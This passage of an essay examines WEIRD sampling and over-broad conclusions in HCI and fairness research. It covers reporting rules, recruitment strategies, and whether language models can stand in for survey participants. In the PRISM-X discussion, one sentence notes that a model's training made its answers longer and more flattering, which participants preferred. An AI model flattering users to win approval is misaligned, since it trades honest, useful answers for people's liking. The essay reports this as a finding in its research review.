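Some of the questionnaire's answer options suit students better than the wider population. Everyone over 30 falls into one age group. The team planned to recruit homemakers, but the occupation options are student, job holder, self-employed and unemployed. None of these accurately describes someone who cares for her family full time, so the data would not identify homemakers, a group that online panels also tend to miss. The questionnaire also doesn't ask about religion or ethnicity, so the team could not tell whether Muslims and Hindus answer the Eid question differently.

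The team tried out the questions on eight to ten people but did not plan a test of measurement equivalence. Such a test would be hard to run later because both languages appear side by side, so nobody would know which version each person had read.

### What carries over between countries

Researchers need some shared questions to find out whether a product serves Indians worse than Canadians, so it would be a mistake to give every country its own concept of fairness and its own questionnaire. The argument for separate national questionnaires would also justify separate ones within a country, since a motorbike means something different in Mumbai than in a village.

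People in different countries share some concerns. Drivers in both Bengaluru and the United States wanted to know how the software rated them. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study of children in seven societies, including India, Senegal and the United States. In all seven, children came to dislike receiving less than another child, while dislike of receiving *more* was more common in the West. Sambasivan and colleagues also expect many of the problems they found in India to exist elsewhere.

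The fairness metrics can also be used in other countries. Researchers can use the equal opportunity formula to compare Dalits with other Indians as easily as women with men. But they need local knowledge to decide which groups to compare, and to judge whether the records are accurate and whether anyone will correct a bad decision.

As a practical compromise, researchers can ask a common set of questions in every country, test those for equivalence, and add local questions that they analyse only within each country. The common set should include "Could you get a wrong decision changed?", while a question about whether a driver can afford the phone calls should stay local, at least until someone finds the same problem elsewhere.

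Local categories such as caste can also matter in the West. A legal researcher whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that Indian engineers from privileged castes had taken their assumptions to Silicon Valley, where white colleagues did not know enough about caste to notice the harm. If that is right, an American company that tests its hiring software only for race and gender bias could miss caste discrimination against its own applicants.

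## From a narrow sample to a claim about all users

A study that leaves out a group can still reach an accurate conclusion if it makes no claim about that group. For example, an American company that tests its hiring software only for race and gender bias can truthfully report those results, but it has no evidence for saying that the software treats all applicants fairly.

Claims about design features often become broader in the same way. Suppose a bank shows an explanation to American members of an online panel, who then notice more of the unfair loan decisions. The result is about those panel members, but the bank may write that explanations help *users*, without mentioning a country or level of schooling.

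A broad claim is sometimes reasonable, since many experimental effects barely vary between samples. Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that young, highly educated Americans may be suitable participants for experiments on Fitts's law, which predicts how long people take to point at a target from its size and distance. They think the same sample could mislead researchers about fairness. Researchers who generalise need a reason to believe that the people they left out would respond similarly, and readers can judge that reason only if it is in the paper.

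### The conclusions of 206 user studies

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined how far researchers generalise. Explainable AI develops ways to show people why a system produced an output, for example by listing the facts that counted most against a loan applicant. In July 2022, Peters and Carman searched three databases for studies that had asked people about such explanations. They kept the 206 English-language papers that were published since 2012 and had more than five participants. Nearly all were from 2019 or later.

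The two researchers coded each paper independently. They used the country or region given in the paper to sort samples into only WEIRD, only non-WEIRD or mixed. They also looked for any sentence that applied the results to people beyond the sample or the population it came from. "Our participants preferred X" counted as restricted, while "users prefer X" counted as unrestricted. A single unrestricted sentence made the whole paper count as unrestricted, even if the authors had been more careful elsewhere. Two people from outside the project recoded a quarter of the papers and mostly agreed with the original coding.

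Of the 206 papers, 99 gave no country or region. The table covers the conclusions of the other 107.

| Participants | Papers | Papers with an unrestricted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Total | 107 | 75 (70%) |

Papers with broader conclusions did not have more diverse samples. Mixed samples appeared in 9% of the papers with unrestricted claims and 13% of the others, and the number of countries did not differ significantly either (p = 0.59). With only 11 mixed samples, these tests could easily miss a modest relationship. Still, 56 of the 75 papers with unrestricted claims had recruited in a single country or region.

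Only 13 of the 206 papers mentioned that culture might affect how people respond to explanations.

Peters and Carman overstate one result in their abstract. They write that most of the studies sampled only Western populations, but the count was 87 of 206, or 42%. The statement is true of the studies that gave a location and probably true of the rest, because researchers who recruit outside the West tend to mention it. They also suggest that the skew may be worse in explainable AI than in HCI generally. Their figure is 81% of papers, compared with 76% in a similar count of CHI papers by Septiandri and colleagues. With only 107 papers, that difference could be due to chance.

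Peters and Carman call a generalisation hasty when it is broader than the paper's evidence and reasons support, so an unrestricted claim can be hasty and still true. Their coding is also strict. A paper with one "users prefer" in the abstract and a full page of limitations counts the same as one that states no limitations. The 70% is therefore not the share of papers that reached a wrong conclusion.

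Literature reviews seldom correct overbroad claims. Peters and Carman also checked 34 reviews of user studies in explainable AI. Of these, 28 did not mention culture, 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling and only one warned against overgeneralising. Twenty-eight made unrestricted claims themselves, including the one with the warning. Another states that people tend to prefer complex explanations to simple ones when they can compare both, in a sentence that does not identify the participants.

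### Internal and external explanations

Peters and Carman doubt that findings about explanations hold everywhere, because psychological studies have found cultural differences in how people explain behaviour. Americans tended to explain it by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China referred more to roles, social norms and circumstances. For example, one person might say that a nurse is helping a patient because she wants to, and another that she is doing so because it is her job.

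Peters and Carman apply this distinction to software. An internal explanation cites something inside the model, often as if the model had a mind, while an external one cites context, rules or the system's task. One of their examples is a program called Wiski that recommends exercises:

- Internal: "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!"
- External: "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

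A review of 206 papers suggests that external explanations, which cite things like social rules or context, may suit many people in collectivist cultures better than internal ones. People in these cultures tend to see themselves as interdependent. Of the papers reviewed, 183 focused on internal explanations and only seven considered external ones.

This hypothesis had no direct test, since none of the 206 papers compared people's responses to internal and external explanations. Peters and Carman offer their paired sentences as material for such an experiment.

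The psychological findings may not carry over to software, because they concern explanations of human behaviour and people may expect something different from a machine. The coding also combines words such as "thinks" with information about what determined the output, though the two could have separate effects. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model rejected her because her income was too low. The coding counts this explanation as internal because it reports a factor in the model's decision, but psychologists would class a low income as external because it is an economic circumstance.

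The two Wiski sentences differ in content as well as style. Only the external one mentions how the exercise suited other users, information that people in any country might find useful. A better experiment would put the same facts in both versions and randomly assign people in each country to one of them. If the hypothesis is right, switching from the internal to the external version will help more in collectivist countries. Researchers should also measure whether people notice bad recommendations, because an explanation can satisfy people without helping them notice them.

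Other findings that Peters and Carman list could be tested in the same way. Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones. East Asian participants preferred indirect advice, such as a remark that drinking water may relieve headaches, to a direct instruction to drink water. Peters and Carman warn that classifying whole countries as individualist or collectivist can stereotype their people, so an experiment should also record differences within each country.

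### Which countries appear in titles

*The Politics of Titling* (Kou, Gray and colleagues, 2018), cited by van Berkel and colleagues, found that CHI papers on non-Western studies name the country in their titles more often than papers on Western studies do. A study of phone sharing in Dhaka might therefore have "Bangladesh" in its title, while the title of a study of phone use in Ohio might mention only "smartphone users".

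Reviewers may contribute to this difference. In the focus groups run by Nigatu and colleagues, researchers who study the Global South said they felt pressure to name the country in their titles, while those who study Western countries rarely did. They also described conflicting demands. Reviewers asked one participant how findings from India would generalise to other Indian languages. Reviewers dismissed two other participants' design recommendations, which were based on studies in Pakistan and Bangladesh, because they would not generalise.

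These accounts are consistent with the pattern in titles. A conference could remove the double standard by asking either all authors or none to name the country. Asking all of them is better for readers, because asking none would remove information about non-Western studies without adding any about Western ones.

### Assuming that people are alike

Some researchers generalise because they believe people everywhere are much the same. In *REFLECTing SPERET*, Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025) asked 20 eye-tracking researchers, who study where people look, to write about the assumptions behind their projects. Many assumed their findings would apply to people in general. One wrote that all humans are "very very similar in their basic perception and cognition". Another was studying how people process English but expected the project to improve understanding of spoken language and human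 behaviour generally.

This assumption is risky even for basic perception, because people in different societies see the Müller-Lyer illusion differently. One respondent assumed that future participants would behave like the current ones but admitted that they might not. Another wrote that the participants were mostly students who volunteered "because we know them".

Hindennach and colleagues do not report how many respondents held each view, and eight of the 20 were master's students. The answers therefore show that some researchers make this assumption, but not how common it is among experienced ones. The team itself also generalises freely when it describes "a research community that is concerned about user privacy" from work with a little over 70 researchers, some of whom it recruited at workshops on privacy and ethics.

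### Rewriting a broad conclusion

Peters and Carman recommend limiting conclusions with phrases such as "our participants" or "US users", words such as "may", and the past tense. In one of their examples, "users are more interested in solutions to errors" becomes "users were more interested in solutions to errors". The new sentence describes what happened in one study, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. Peters and Carman did not test whether such edits change what readers conclude.

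A more useful revision says who took part and how the result varied. Suppose the bank's team writes:

> Explanations help users notice unfair loan decisions.

The team tested 700 graduates and 300 non-graduates and showed the explanation to half of each group. Without it, 50% of both groups noticed an unfair decision. With it, 70% of graduates did, but still only 50% of non-graduates. A properly limited version would be:

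Among 1,000 American adults from an online panel, 70% of them graduates, an explanation raised the share who noticed an unfair decision from 50% to 64%. The increase was 20 percentage points for graduates (95% interval: 13 to 27). Non-graduates showed no increase, but the interval of −11 to 11 points does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

This is too long for a title, but "An explanation helped American graduates notice unfair loan decisions" would fit.

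Careful wording makes a paper more accurate but adds no evidence about people it didn't study. If every team limited its claims to American graduates, designers could trust the papers but would learn nothing from them about their other customers.

### Statements of constraints on generality

Authors can also state how broadly they expect a result to hold, and why. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed in 2017 that papers include a statement of "constraints on generality". As Peters and Carman describe it, authors use this statement to name the study population and give reasons for thinking the sample represents that population or a broader one.

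The bank's team might say that it expects a similar effect among graduates who don't join online panels, because reading the explanation requires no special experience with computers. It might also say that it can't make a prediction for people who left school at sixteen, because the study included too few of them. Another team could then test the prediction about graduates, and a designer would know not to rely on the result for people who left school early.

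The caveat "our results may not generalise to other populations" is true of almost every study and gives no reason to expect a difference. Sherman's objection that any finding could fail to generalise in endless ways applies to caveats this general, but it is weaker against one that names only the few characteristics likely to affect the results.

Peters and Carman recommend that authors either report participants' cultural backgrounds or provide such a statement. Authors should do both when they can. Readers need a description of the participants to check whether a sample represents American graduates.

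### What conferences ask for in 2026

CHI advises authors about narrow samples, but its guides don't include a compulsory list of participant details to report. CHI 2026's *Guide to a Successful Submission* tells authors to think about whom their research includes and excludes, and to "make claims accordingly". The CHI 2025 advice was almost identical, and the CHI 2027 guide keeps it.

CHI's review form covers a paper's significance, originality, research quality, clarity and use of earlier work. It has no separate question about whether the conclusions fit the sample, so reviewers have to raise the issue under another heading. According to CHI 2026's *Guide to Reviewing Papers*, a lack of transparency can be grounds to doubt a contribution, but the guide does not specify what authors must report about their participants.

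Other advice from CHI may encourage broad claims. The organisers say that they typically reject about 75% of submissions and that a paper's contribution and significance matter most. An author who has tested an idea on thirty students therefore has an incentive to present it as an advance for users in general.

The rules on anonymity can also discourage authors from describing where a study took place. CHI 2026's *Papers Review Process* lists the locations of user studies as an example of information that can reveal the authors' institution. The organisers may reject a paper without review if it contains such information. Authors can usually avoid the problem by naming the country but not the university, and adding the university after acceptance.

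ACM FAccT (2026) is firmer about where limitations belong. Its guide for authors says they should appear in the main body of the paper, not in the optional statements at the end. The only compulsory statement covers the use of generative AI, including for correcting grammar, and the guide has no similar rule about where participants lived. FAccT's guidance for reviewers asks them to flag ethical concerns such as unfair pay and discrimination, but the list has no separate item for conclusions that go beyond the sample (ACM FAccT, 2026).

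The *Ethical Impact Statement Guidelines* for FG 2025, a conference on face and gesture recognition, ask authors to consider how readers might misunderstand their work. One example is a study of participants from a single region whose findings readers apply to every region. The guidelines treat this misunderstanding as a possible cause of harm to society, so authors cannot dismiss it as the reader's mistake.

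*Not at CHI* (Dix, 2026) describes a CHI panel on whether HCI could learn from formal standards such as CONSORT, which medical researchers use to report randomised trials. Dix notes that researchers in education and psychology can struggle to agree on what counts as quality, and that these fields have often adopted standard ways of presenting results instead. Standard formats help reviewers concentrate on specific points and may make their reviews more consistent.

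A checklist for HCI could include the question "Does the abstract claim more than the sample supports?" It should not set a minimum number of participants. One researcher in the study by Nigatu and colleagues said that reviewers often objected to the lack of a system test on hundreds of people, although the research was still at the stage of identifying a community's needs. A minimum that excluded such early, small studies would make the evidence narrower.

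### Whether reporting rules change conclusions

Little evidence suggests that requiring authors to report more about their participants makes them narrow their claims. Peters and Carman analysed the conclusions of 107 papers that all reported participants' country or region, and 70% still made unrestricted claims. Authors might write more carefully if they also had to justify their generalisations.

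Conferences can persuade authors to add text to their papers. In 2024, FAccT's programme chairs recommended positionality statements, in which authors describe how their backgrounds influence their work. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) report that the recommendation greatly increased the use of these statements. The increase does not show that authors changed their methods or conclusions. The main eye-tracking conference also introduced a privacy and ethics statement in 2024, and Hindennach and colleagues note that its effect on researchers' ethical reasoning has not been studied.

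A conference could test a new rule by comparing papers from before and after it was introduced. Peters and Carman's coding method would suit this well, because adding a limitations paragraph does not change a paper's category if "users prefer" remains in the abstract. If the share of papers with unrestricted claims fell from 70% to 50%, a sample of about 95 papers from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The organisers should also code papers from a similar conference without the rule, in case authors everywhere were becoming more careful.

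### The privacy cost of detailed reporting

Reporting more about participants can make them easier to identify. Peters and Carman suggest asking about nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and cultural values. A study of hiring or credit may also need to ask about schooling, employment and past rejections.

Even broad demographic categories can identify individual participants. Four age groups, two genders, three levels of schooling, three kinds of work status and five ethnic groups produce 360 combinations. The median study of perceived fairness has 34 participants. If a study of that size published a table with one row per person, many participants would probably have a combination that nobody else in the table shared. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part might then recognise their row and learn that they had once been refused a loan.

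Nigatu and colleagues had to make this trade-off in their own paper. To protect participants' anonymity, they gave the continent or region of each person's institution but not the country, so readers cannot tell how many worked in the United States.

Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing separate totals for each characteristic, merging small categories and letting people decline to answer. Separate totals leave out some useful information, such as whether the unemployed participants were also the ones without degrees. The bank's team could therefore publish the explanation's effect by level of schooling, which its claim depends on, and give only totals for age and ethnicity.

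Researchers also need a reason to collect each detail. A team needs to know participants' ethnicity if it wants to say a lending rule seems fair to every ethnic group, but probably not if it is testing whether people can find a button. ACM FAccT expects researchers who rely on sensitive user data to store it securely, respect privacy and, where appropriate, obtain informed consent. Both FAccT and CHI 2027 refer authors to a 2021 policy from their parent organisation, the Association for Computing Machinery, on research involving humans.

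When researchers cannot safely collect or publish a detail about their participants, they can still narrow their claims. A team that does not know how many of its participants were unemployed should not say that its explanation helps unemployed people.

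## Recruiting more widely, and replacing participants with language models

A team that wants to claim its explanation helps unemployed people has to test it with unemployed people. Researchers can recruit beyond their usual participants in several ways. Since about 2023, some have also proposed asking a language model to answer as the people missing from their studies would, instead of recruiting them.

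### Multi-country panels with quotas

The quickest way to add countries is to run the same study in each of them through an online panel, with quotas for each demographic group. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in PRISM, a 2023 dataset of people's judgements of chat assistants. The PRISM team recruited 1,500 people on Prolific. In the United Kingdom and the United States, it matched samples of 300 to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, it ran 33 separate national studies and balanced men and women where it could.

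PRISM reached many people a single American study would have missed, but its sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. About 40% of the places went to two countries with roughly 5% of the world's population, and no quota covered education or employment. The dataset's "75 countries" probably counts where participants were born, since the team recruited in only 35.

Panels are cheap. In 2025, Kirk's team invited the participants back and paid them £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average. At that rate, 600 participants would cost about £6,200 before the platform's fees.

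There is less evidence that the wider sample led to a better product. Kirk and colleagues trained a small language model on the pooled PRISM judgements and tested it on 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries. These participants were about 1.6 times as likely to rank it first as they were to rank first the same model without that training. But the experiment had no comparison model trained only on Americans' judgements, so the benefit may have come from extra feedback of any kind. The participants had also supplied the training data, and the training made the model's answers longer and more flattering, which people preferred.

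### Volunteer websites

LabintheWild is a website where people take short experiments for no pay and then see how their results compare with other people's. It can reach people who would never join a paid panel, including those in countries where panels have few members. Researchers save on participant fees but have to design a study that people will finish out of curiosity. This may be easier with a quiz about website design than with 40 questions about loan decisions.

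Volunteer sites miss people who are offline or who never come across the link. Linxen and colleagues cited an estimate that 49% of the world's population had no internet access. The share is probably lower now, but people without access are still the least likely to appear in any online study.

Linxen and colleagues recommend more online research. One of them, Katharina Reinecke, helped create LabintheWild, a platform for online experiments. Many of CHI's multi-country studies were already online, but that does not show that moving a typical study online would make its sample more varied.

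### Field partnerships

Researchers can also recruit through an organisation that people already know, such as a union, a clinic or a job centre. The study of rickshaw drivers in Bengaluru recruited through a social enterprise and a drivers' campaign group. Almost half of its participants had no more than a primary education.

This is the best evidence that any of the recruitment methods can reach people with little schooling. Recruiting through partner organisations is also slow, needs staff who speak the local language and usually produces a small sample. The choice of partner affects who is in the sample too. A job centre can reach people who have registered as unemployed but not those who have given up looking, and a campaign group's members may have more complaints than other drivers. Partnerships are therefore better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

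Linxen and colleagues point out that HCI researchers rarely publish what they learn about recruiting in unfamiliar places, including what failed. Each new team may therefore repeat the same mistakes.

### Authors and reviewers from more countries

Most researchers recruit where they work, so studies at a conference with more authors in Kenya should have more Kenyan participants. Linxen and colleagues suggest lower registration fees, remote attendance and joint events with regional conferences in Asia. Septiandri and colleagues propose "speed dating" at FAccT, in which attendees from different places talk for five minutes in the hope of starting collaborations. Nobody has measured whether these measures change who takes part in studies.

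Septiandri and colleagues correlated the number of countries in which a paper's authors worked with characteristics of the participants' countries. The table gives the correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative values mean that teams spread across more countries tended to recruit in countries with less schooling, industry, income or democracy.

| Participants' countries | CHI | FAccT |
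|---|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.10) |
| Industrialisation | −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.14) | −0.07 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Income | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.16) | −0.06 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Democracy | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.20) |

At CHI the relationship is clear but weak, with even the strongest correlation accounting for only about 5% of the variation between papers. The FAccT results do not contradict this, because every FAccT interval includes both zero and the CHI estimate. With 128 papers, the audit had too little data to show whether international teams make no difference at FAccT or as much difference as at CHI.

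A second test was less favourable. The auditors compared papers with authors in one country to papers with authors in several, measuring how strongly each set favoured educated, rich and democratic countries. They then shuffled the papers at random to see how large a gap chance would produce. They call the CHI result for schooling significant, but the gap in their table is 0.11 and shuffling produced gaps of up to 0.12. None of the eight gaps, four for each conference, was larger than chance could explain.

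The direction of causation is also unclear. A team may become international because it has already decided to study several countries. The number of countries is also a poor guide to which ones they are, since a team from Toronto and London counts the same as one from Toronto and Dhaka.

More non-Western authors would probably recruit more non-Western participants. Many of them might be students at the authors' universities, so the samples could become less Western without becoming less educated.

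Linxen and colleagues also want every CHI paper to have at least one non-Western reviewer, who might notice a conclusion that would not hold elsewhere. This could put a heavy load on a few people. If each paper has three reviewers and 15% of all reviewers work outside the West, those reviewers would each have to write almost three times as many reviews as a Western colleague to meet the target.

### Replications in other countries

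Repeating a published study elsewhere is the most direct way to find out whether its result holds there. When researchers ran the Public Goods Game in new countries, they found that letting players punish each other did not always increase cooperation. But a replication can span many countries and still recruit a narrow range of people. Many Labs 2 covered 36 countries and territories, and its participants were students and online workers.

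A replication also needs enough participants to show a difference between countries. Suppose a bank shows an explanation to half of 1,000 Canadians, and 64% of those who see it notice an unfair decision, compared with 50% of those who don't. A team in Kenya repeats the study with 200 people and finds 57% and 50%. Only the Canadian result is statistically significant, but the explanation may still work equally well in Kenya, because the 95% interval for the Kenyan effect runs from −7 to 21 points, which includes the Canadian effect of 14. The gap between the two effects is 7 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 22, so the Kenyan study is too small to show whether the countries differ.

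Few researchers have much reason to run the larger study, because CHI's reviewers judge papers partly on originality. Supporters of replication, including the organisers of the RepliCHI workshops at CHI, have tried to get it more recognition.

### Dividing 600 places between groups

Whichever method a team uses, it has to decide how many people to recruit from each group. Suppose a bank can afford 600 participants, and three groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of its customers. A proportional sample has 480, 90 and 30 people. An equal sample has 200 from each group. The bank could also compromise with 360, 120 and 120.

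The table shows how far a 95% interval extends in each direction, in percentage points, if about half of each group considers the lending rule fair. The overall figures for the equal and compromise samples assume that the bank reweights the groups to their true shares.

| Estimate | Proportional | Equal | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval among all customers | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Approval in the smallest group | 17.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
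| Gap between the largest and smallest groups | 18.4 | 9.8 | 10.3 |

The proportional sample is best for a claim about all customers, such as "most of our customers think the rule is fair" or "the explanation helps the average customer". For that purpose, the bank has to reweight the equal sample, which is then only as precise as a proportional sample of about 300 people. But the equal sample is much better for claims that compare groups, such as "the assistant makes no more mistakes with one group than another", because a proportional sample could easily miss a gap of 15 points.

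The compromise weakens claims about overall approval and about the gap between groups only slightly, so it is probably the best choice for a bank that wants to report both.

### Objections to wider recruitment

Some researchers worry that recruiting in poorer countries can be extractive, with outsiders collecting information and taking the benefits home. Linxen and colleagues give the example of Western companies using such research to increase their sales in non-Western markets. They reply that wider recruitment has to come with more non-Western authors, funders and technology leaders, and with proper credit for local collaborators. This answers the objection only if those collaborators help choose the research question. Participants may not benefit from a study designed in Seattle, even if the local co-author who recruited them gets a publication.

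Paying everyone the same may also leave some people in poorer countries feeling unable to refuse. A payment of £10.40 for a 52-minute session is modest in Britain, but it is more than a day's wages where people earn £1 an hour. Paying local wages would avoid this but give a Kenyan less than a tenth of what a Briton gets for the same work. Equal pay is easier to defend for a low-risk survey, because little harm can come to someone who agrees mainly for the money. If a study is risky enough for that to be a worry, the researchers should make it safer and keep the pay equal.

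Small communities may also get too many requests to take part in research. In the bank's equal sample, a member of the smallest group is almost seven times as likely to be recruited as in the proportional one. If a dialect has 2,000 adult speakers and ten teams each want 100 of them every year, half the community could be taking part in research annually. Teams can reduce the burden by sharing recordings and by over-recruiting only for claims that need it. If they left the community out, its members would get no requests, but nobody would know whether the products they use work for them.

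### Language models as stand-ins

Simulated participants seem to avoid all these difficulties. In a method called silicon sampling, a researcher writes a short profile, such as "I am a 52-year-old woman in Poland. I left school at sixteen and am looking for work." The researcher then gives a language model the profile and a survey question with its answer options, and asks it to reply as that person. Repeating this with hundreds of profiles that match the make-up of a population produces a table that looks like survey results.

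Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing participants with language models. Fourteen of the 16 sources mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned making data more diverse, and six mentioned protecting people from harmful tasks. One paper estimated that a language model cost about a thirtieth as much as workers on Mechanical Turk. The argument about diversity is the most relevant here because the models would stand in for the people whom researchers find hard to recruit.

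Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with language models conflicts with the reasons for including people in research. They think participants should have some power over the research as well as supply data. A person can refuse to answer, object to the question, leave, or report the study to a regulator. When a model takes that person's place, the developers keep all the control. Agnew and colleagues think this is especially troubling for groups that research has long excluded or exploited.

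Their objection is strongest for studies that help decide what a company builds. It is weaker for a five-minute online survey, in which human respondents have hardly any power either. The reviewers also argue that researchers understand an answer partly by imagining themselves in the respondent's position, which they cannot credibly do with a model. But a simulation could be useful without shared experience if its predictions were reliable, and researchers can test whether they are.

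### Flattened portrayals of groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models with 3,200 Americans recruited through Prolific. They used versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna available in July and August 2023. The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision, and participants answered most questions in their own words.

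The team collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders who imagined belonging to it, then measured which the models' answers resembled more. On the question of what life is like for the group in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When prompted to respond to a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 produced an answer about being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Blindness has little to do with most people's views on immigration, though sighted people might expect such an answer.

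The researchers think this happens because online text seldom identifies its author's background, so a sentence that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see. The models also misportrayed white people on this question, in 23 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because white people rarely write about being white.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only about three. When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4's output, the answers became nonsense before they became as varied as the human ones. Giving the model a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of real group members, but did not remove the difference.

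Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, so the problem depends on the question asked. They expect the misportrayal to persist in newer models trained the same way, but make no claim about models trained differently. None of the 16 identities concerned schooling or employment.

### WEIRD values in the models

A model's usual opinions may also be closer to those of people in some countries than in others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared answers to World Values Survey questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen with those of people in 66 countries. All five models' answers were closer to those of people in Western and democratic countries. The rank correlation between a country's level of democracy and the similarity of its people's answers to the model's was 0.42 for GPT-3.5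 and 0.30 for BLOOM, which its developers trained on text in 46 languages.

The team also asked GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to judge whether each answer violated a human right. They found violations in 15.6% of BLOOM's answers, 14.0% of Qwen's and 11.9% of GPT-4's. The team concludes that less WEIRD models are more likely to give such answers. The evidence is weak because only five models were tested, and the rate for GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of them, was 13.9%, almost the same as Qwen's. The three judges were also rating some of their own answers, although they agreed with human judgements in 91% of a sample of 150.

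A language model's answer can respect human rights and still be a poor imitation of a survey respondent's. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of people in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. Most people would want a chat assistant to give that answer, but a researcher who used it to estimate opinion in Tajikistan would overlook a serious problem there. The models were not told to answer as people from any particular country, so the experiment measured their default answers rather than their ability to simulate people in Tajikistan.

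### What simulations predict well and badly

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The study used 685 real respondents in each of 30 countries. Each model received a profile of up to 20 facts about each respondent and was prompted to answer as that person.

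Given only a respondent's age, birth year and gender, Qwen produced average answers for each country that were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Further details did not consistently help, and information about schooling, work and income made the ranking of countries slightly worse. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries gave estimates with less than a third of the error.

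Within countries, the median correlation between a person's real answer and the simulated one was at most 0.03, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. Simulating an unemployed Pole who left school early therefore gives researchers very little information about how real Poles in that position differ from other Poles.

Some of the errors came from the format of the answer scale. On questions where a lower number meant stronger agreement, Qwen often ranked the countries backwards. Labelling the ends of the scale in words mostly corrected this. Larger models may also do better than the two in the study.

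Other results are more favourable:

- **Experiments.** Wang cites research in which GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), language models have made such predictions about as well as human forecasters.
- **Better profiles.** *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that giving GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a persona brought their answers closer to people's.
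- **Interviews.** In a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that Wang describes, models that had material from a person's own interview or survey reproduced that person's answers 82–86% as consistently as the person did two weeks later. They were also more even in accuracy across racial groups than models that had only demographic facts.
- **Earlier answers.** *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gave models about 175 of each person's survey answers. This reduced the error in the distribution of simulated answers by 29% on average, compared with using seven demographic facts.

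Many survey experiments have similar effects on most Americans, so a language model can predict the average effect without knowing how people differ. A model can therefore succeed with experiments and still fail to predict individuals. A claim that a product is fair to different groups usually depends on how people differ.

The interview method works much better, but researchers first have to find and interview the people. It could save them from questioning the same people again, though they can't use it to learn about a group that nobody has interviewed.

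### Real and simulated users in PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues also tested simulated users of chat assistants. Each of their 530 participants talked to four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographic details and written statements about their values and what they wanted from AI. In one version it ranked the models after reading the person's real conversations, and in the other after holding its own.

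| Result | Real people | GPT-4o, real conversations | GPT-4o, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the person's favourite | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Ranked the first-listed model best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the last-listed model best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

The 69% in the table is how often participants' own scores and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on a favourite. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o was better than chance but far less accurate than the participants' own scores. It also strongly favoured whichever model came first.

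Overall, the simulated users' preferences correlated with the real ones at 0.98 to 0.99. But this covers only four models, and in one version GPT-4o reversed the top two. Such a correlation can support a rough choice between products that clearly differ in popularity.

The conversations were less realistic. Real people brought up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, while GPT-4o tended to raise safer subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. It was also more polite and agreed more readily. A company that relied on these simulated users could miss failures that occur only when someone is blunt, makes spelling mistakes or raises a sensitive subject.

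GPT-4o was released in 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as relatively simple. The leading models of late 2026 may be better at simulating participants, but none of the experiments described here tested them.

### Adding simulated answers to real ones

If a researcher added 1,000 simulated participants to 30 real ones from a small group and treated all 1,030 as people, the 95% confidence interval would shrink from about 18 percentage points each way to 3, but the estimate would come mostly from the model's simulated answers.

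There is a valid way to combine them. The researcher simulates the 30 real people as well, measures how far the simulated answers are from the real ones, and uses the difference to correct the average of the 1,000. If *r* is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, and there are many simulated respondents, *n* real people are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²)

people. With the correlation of 0.03 from the European study, 30 people are still worth 30. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 40, and with 0.8 they are worth 83. Simulated answers can therefore stretch a small sample, but only if the model predicts individuals well, and the researcher needs real members of the group to find out whether it does.

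### Piloting a questionnaire

Using a model to improve a questionnaire is much safer than using it to replace the respondents, because the model's mistakes don't become findings. A model can point out a missing answer option, such as "homemaker", or suggest ways someone might misread a question. Wang and colleagues accept pilot studies as a reasonable use. They also found that researchers who only want a wide range of ideas don't need to ask the model to play a Black woman or a blind man, because random personas with hobbies and pets produced answers at least as varied.

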